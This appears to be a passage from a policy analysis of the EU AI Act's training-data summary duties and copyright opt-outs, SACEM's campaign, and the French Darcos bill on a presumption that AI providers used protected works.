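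If the site ranks 250,000th, it is one of 1.8 million domains missing from the list. Its absence therefore does not rule out that the developer used her song. A start-up that had scraped the same two million domains would have to name only 1,000 of them.

She might learn more if the developer had used Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, instead of its own crawler. The summary would not list the lyrics site, because the domain rule does not apply to public datasets. But the developer would have to name Common Crawl if the dataset counted as large, and she could then look up the page in the archive's public index. She still could not be sure that the song remained after the developer's filtering, which the summary describes only in general terms.

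She could also ask the developer directly. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. The recommendation is voluntary and refers to works that rightholders themselves "have made available" on a domain, so it may not cover a lyrics site that published the song without permission.

### The summaries published so far

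In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) drew up 242 criteria for grading the summaries, 46 of them on scraped data. The criteria cover transparency, meaning that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, meaning that people can find the document, understand it and act on it to defend their rights. By 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, they had found only five summaries to grade, none from a major developer. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026).

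Most large developers have since published some summaries. In an update on the website of its *GPAI Training Transparency* project, the AI Accountability Lab counts 80, of which it has graded 64 from A+ to F. For usefulness, 11 received a B+ or better, 26 a C or C+, and 27 a D+ or worse. The best come mostly from smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The summaries for Mistral Large 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each received a C.

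The lab found vague and incomplete answers in the summaries, which limit what rightholders can do with them. Its biggest difficulty was finding the summaries, because providers follow no consistent practice on where to publish them. It also lists 46 models, including Google's video generator Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, that in its preliminary view need a summary but for which it found none. Suno appears on none of the lab's lists.

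These grades reflect the researchers' own criteria, and a D+ does not prove a breach of the law. But they undercut Keller's 2023 expectation that high-level descriptions would let outsiders judge whether a developer had used lawful sources. The Template is partly at fault, because a provider could answer every question properly and the composer in the example would still not know whether it had used her song.

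### Deadlines and enforcement

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps in it if they explain why the information is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve. The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models.

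Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints.

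The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the EU's copyright rules. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not answering.

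## The campaign after adoption: implementing rules and the burden of proof

The AI Act left much of the detail of its copyright duties to the Template and the Code of Practice. GESAC and its allies tried to regain in these documents what they had lost in the trilogue, but by July 2025 they had mostly failed. SACEM then backed a French bill that would ease rightholders' burden of proof in court.

### The template France proposed

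While the EU was preparing the Template, the French culture minister asked a task force chaired by Alexandra Bensamoun to draft one that France could defend in Brussels. Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) presented the result, *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, on 9 December 2024 to the CSPLA, the council that advises the minister on copyright. The text was not SACEM's, and the task force consulted AI companies as well as rightholders, but it asked for almost as much as SACEM's coalition had in 2023.

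Providers would only have to give a general description of works in the public domain or under a free licence. For everything else, they would have to explain how they had collected the data and on what legal basis. For scraped pages, they would have to publish the web addresses and the dates of collection. The composer in the earlier example could then find the page with her lyrics and check whether the crawler collected it before or after SACEM's opt-out, which the Template does not let her do.

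Bensamoun and Ferreira argued that a summary could disclose a model's "ingredients", meaning the works, without revealing its "recipe", meaning techniques such as filtering. They accepted that the summary would then list some works that never reached the model because the provider had filtered them out. The provider would have to show that it had done so.

Although Maurel wants full transparency, he agrees with the European Commission that a "summary" cannot be an exhaustive list of works. He sees no clear reason, though, for the 10% threshold for domains. In its reply to MEPs, *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2026), the Commission defended the Template as an overview that lets rightholders assess the use of their content. An overview may help SACEM negotiate, since it shows roughly how much audio a developer used, but it is of little use in court.

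### The coalition's rejection of the Code

On 28 March 2025, a coalition of 37 European and international bodies rejected the third draft of the Code. GESAC signed, as did CISAC, the worldwide confederation of authors' societies, but SACEM is not on the list. The coalition wrote that it would rather have no code than one so flawed. SNEP's *Déclaration conjointe des titulaires de droit sur le 3eme projet de code*, a French version published by the record producers' association, sets out its main objections:

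- Several commitments asked providers only for "reasonable efforts" to comply with copyright law.
- The draft weakened the checks on datasets obtained from third parties, which could encourage providers to use illegal sources.
- Robots.txt was the only opt-out method that the draft fully recognised.
- Providers no longer had to disclose whether and how they respected opt-outs.
- Providers had to accept complaints, but the draft did not say what they should do to resolve them.

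The final Code partly met the objection about robots.txt by requiring signatories to honour other widely used machine-readable opt-outs as well. Its crawling commitments still do not cover third-party datasets.

On 30 July 2025, 40 bodies rejected the whole package of Code, Template and accompanying guidelines. GESAC signed again, and SACEM is again missing from the list. In the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), the signatories called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and complained that the Commission largely ignored the people these duties were meant to help. They asked the Commission to revisit the package, and Parliament and the member states to challenge it. Unlike the March text, the statement identifies no particular clause to change.

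The Commission kept the package but told MEPs that it would monitor how the Template worked and review it if necessary, and that the Code was open to updates. It was also finishing a study on a register of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. Such a register could help SACEM more than a stricter rule on robots.txt, because it would tie the opt-out to the song instead of the website that hosts it.

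The French culture minister, Rachida Dati, viewed the Code more favourably than the coalition did. In a statement from the Ministère de la Culture, she said France had ensured that the Code did not replace copyright law and that it banned training on pirate sites. The first point was already true, and the second overstates the commitment, which covers only sites officially recognised as persistent infringers. Dati also said that any use of a protected work requires permission and payment, which is hard to reconcile with the text and data mining exception when the rightsholder has not opted out.

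### From disclosure to a presumption of use

In June 2025, Bensamoun and Joëlle Farchy delivered another report to the CSPLA, on payment for cultural content used by AI. They proposed, among other measures, a presumption of use, which GESAC and other bodies had already requested in 2023. The same month, the culture and economy ministries opened talks between rightholders and AI companies.

A Senate committee drew up a fallback plan in July, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026). If the talks failed, senators would propose a presumption of use, and if that failed too, they would tax the revenue AI companies earn in France. The talks ended in late November without an agreement on payment. In December, senators Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias filed the bill.

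SACEM supported the bill in its own name, signing the press release *Présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels par les IA* (2025) on 17 December alongside SACD, SCAM, Adami, ADAGP and several press and film organisations. The signatories argued that the bill would also benefit AI developers, because inaction could eventually harm their models' performance. Similarly, according to the Senate's briefing, developers will have less good human work to train on if AI weakens the creative sector.

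Cécile Rap-Veber also warned a National Assembly round table on 27 May 2026 that AI-generated tracks could crowd out human music. Maurel's report cites figures from the streaming service Deezer that partly support this warning. Nearly half of the tracks uploaded each day are AI-generated, but they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. SACEM renewed its call for the bill at CISAC's 2026 general assembly in Paris, according to Music In Africa's *SACEM renews call for French AI copyright bill*.

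### How the presumption would work

The bill's single article would require courts in civil disputes to presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if something about the system's development, deployment or output made this likely. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

Maurel gives examples of both kinds of clue. Those about development would include evidence that a model has memorised a work, or proof that a developer used pirate libraries, as emerged about Anthropic in a 2025 US case. An output that resembles a protected work or imitates its author's style could also trigger the presumption.

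The presumption would partly make up for a training-content summary that lacks detail. If the composer found the lyrics site on a developer's list of domains and got the developer's chatbot to reproduce her chorus, she would present both facts to the court. If the judge then found it likely that the developer had used her song, the developer would have to show that its crawler had skipped her page or that it had filtered out the lyrics. Only the developer has the records that could show this, and the Template does not require it to publish them.

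She would not automatically win. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws and is France's highest administrative court, stressed in March 2026 that the bill presumes use, not infringement. The court would still have to decide whether the use was unlawful, for instance because the developer copied the song after SACEM's opt-out or took it from an illegal source. The bill does not address when the copying happened or settle which country's law applies to training abroad. The question of which law applies also arose in GEMA's case against Suno.

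The clues also vary in strength. Copyright does not protect style as such, and a model could pick up a singer's style from covers or from other artists she influenced. If a song never appeared in the output, only other evidence about the training data could trigger the presumption. A chatbot may also have found a text through a live web search instead of learning it in training. In the Like Company case, Szpunar found no evidence of training on the publisher's articles but concluded that Google's chatbot had presumably used them to answer users. The French bill refers to "use" without distinguishing training from answering users, so a court might presume that a provider used an article without knowing whether the provider trained a model on it.

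### Objections from Mistral and the technology industry

Providers argue that they cannot prove a work was not used. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this proof impossible and predicts more lawsuits and harm to French AI. Maurel replies that companies in other industries must be able to trace what goes into their products, and the Senate's briefing adds that processing data on a huge scale is what AI companies do. The reply is persuasive for developers with complete records, because they can search those records for a song. It is weaker for older models and for datasets bought from others, where the records may not exist. The Senate committee also extended the presumption to cases already in progress, so some developers would face a burden they could not have planned for.

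According to Maurel, providers also say that the bill would reward litigation and clog the courts. He answers that lawsuits are expensive for rightholders and that the main aim is to make AI companies agree licences before anyone sues. These two answers conflict, because a developer will only pay to avoid a lawsuit if it thinks one is likely. SACEM can pose that threat and an individual songwriter rarely can, so SACEM stands to gain more from the bill.

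Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, opposed the bill on grounds of technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). He would prefer a tax, an option the senators had kept in reserve in case the presumption failed. A tax would serve SACEM's purpose less well because it would bring in money without giving rightholders the power to refuse use of their works, on which SACEM's licences depend. The digital industry body Afnum called for negotiation instead of litigation. Rightholders could reply that the government's talks had already failed when developers had little reason to pay.

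The industry also warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, but gave no example (Boero, 2026, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*). The warning has some basis, because a national rule creates a legal risk that a developer would not face in a neighbouring country. But the bill would not outlaw any use that is lawful today, and developers that withdrew would lose their French customers.

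The Conseil d'État rejected some opponents' argument that France could not legislate here because the EU had already done so. It held that each member state may set its own rules of evidence for claims based on EU law, and it found no constitutional obstacle. It recommended adjustments, and the Senate committee then limited the presumption to civil cases and replaced "exploited" with "used", to avoid interfering with the reproduction right, which EU law governs.

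### The bill in the National Assembly

The Senate adopted the bill unanimously in April 2026, and the Assembly's culture committee then approved it without changes. The full Assembly was due to debate it on 11 June. According to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, deputies had filed more than a hundred amendments by then, and they ran out of time before reaching the bill.

The Socialist group put the bill back on the agenda for 19 November, one of the days when a single group chooses what deputies debate. By 17 November it had slipped to seventh place. The committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, but deputies from the far-right Rassemblement national then filed a series of further amendments, Burnod (2026) reported in *PPL Darcos*. She wrote that they were trying to slow the bill down, as President Macron's party had done before them.

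Deputies again ran out of time to vote on the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). It remains pending and needs a new place on the agenda. If the Assembly amends it, it must go back to the Senate.

### The push for new EU law

Maurel calls the French bill a second-best solution, because only the EU can impose full transparency or replace the opt-out with a duty to ask permission first. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for new rules by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Axel Voss drafted the resolution, having failed in 2023 to get a duty to ask permission into the AI Act. SACEM's head of European and international affairs, Héloïse Fontanel, discussed Voss's report in an April bulletin from SNAC (2026), a French union of authors and composers.

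Parliament's presumption goes further than the French one. It would apply when a provider had not been fully transparent, so a songwriter would not need to find a clue in the model's output. The 2023 letter that GESAC signed had proposed a similar trigger. Parliament's presumption would also carry all the legal consequences of copyright infringement, while the French bill leaves infringement for the court to decide. A provider with a lawful basis for using a work could therefore be liable merely for keeping poor records. Parliament also asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences, which would suit SACEM.

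The resolution is not binding, and the Commission did not commit to a presumption. It said it would study whether rightholders needed more help to obtain information, and that it was reviewing the 2019 copyright directive, including whether the text and data mining exception was still appropriate. It then opened a consultation on copyright and AI, which ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

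Eleven member states, led by Germany, were calling for new copyright rules on 17 November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). When culture ministers met in Brussels three days later, the number had risen to fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*. The fifteen asked the Commission to propose a law as soon as possible. This was a reversal for France and Germany, which had opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. GESAC and Tobias Holzmüller, GEMA's chief executive, welcomed the move as an "important signal", according to Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*.

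The number of supporters is disputed. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), published on 3 December, counts thirteen states. The difference matters because the Council normally needs at least fifteen of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population, to pass a Commission proposal. Even fifteen supporters of a request might not all vote for a specific text, and the Commission has not yet proposed one.

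### SACEM's licences for AI

SACEM's efforts to license its repertoire for AI training are at an early stage. France's supervisory commission for collective management organisations still referred to "first" licences in its 2026 annual report. It advised seven societies, including SACEM, to agree on common principles for these contracts, according to *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (Loupia, 2026).

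Common principles would make it harder for a developer to sign with the cheapest society and use that deal to push down the others' terms. The societies could also use them to settle whether a songwriter who wants no AI company to use her work can stay out of the licence, a question Spitz raised about SACEM.
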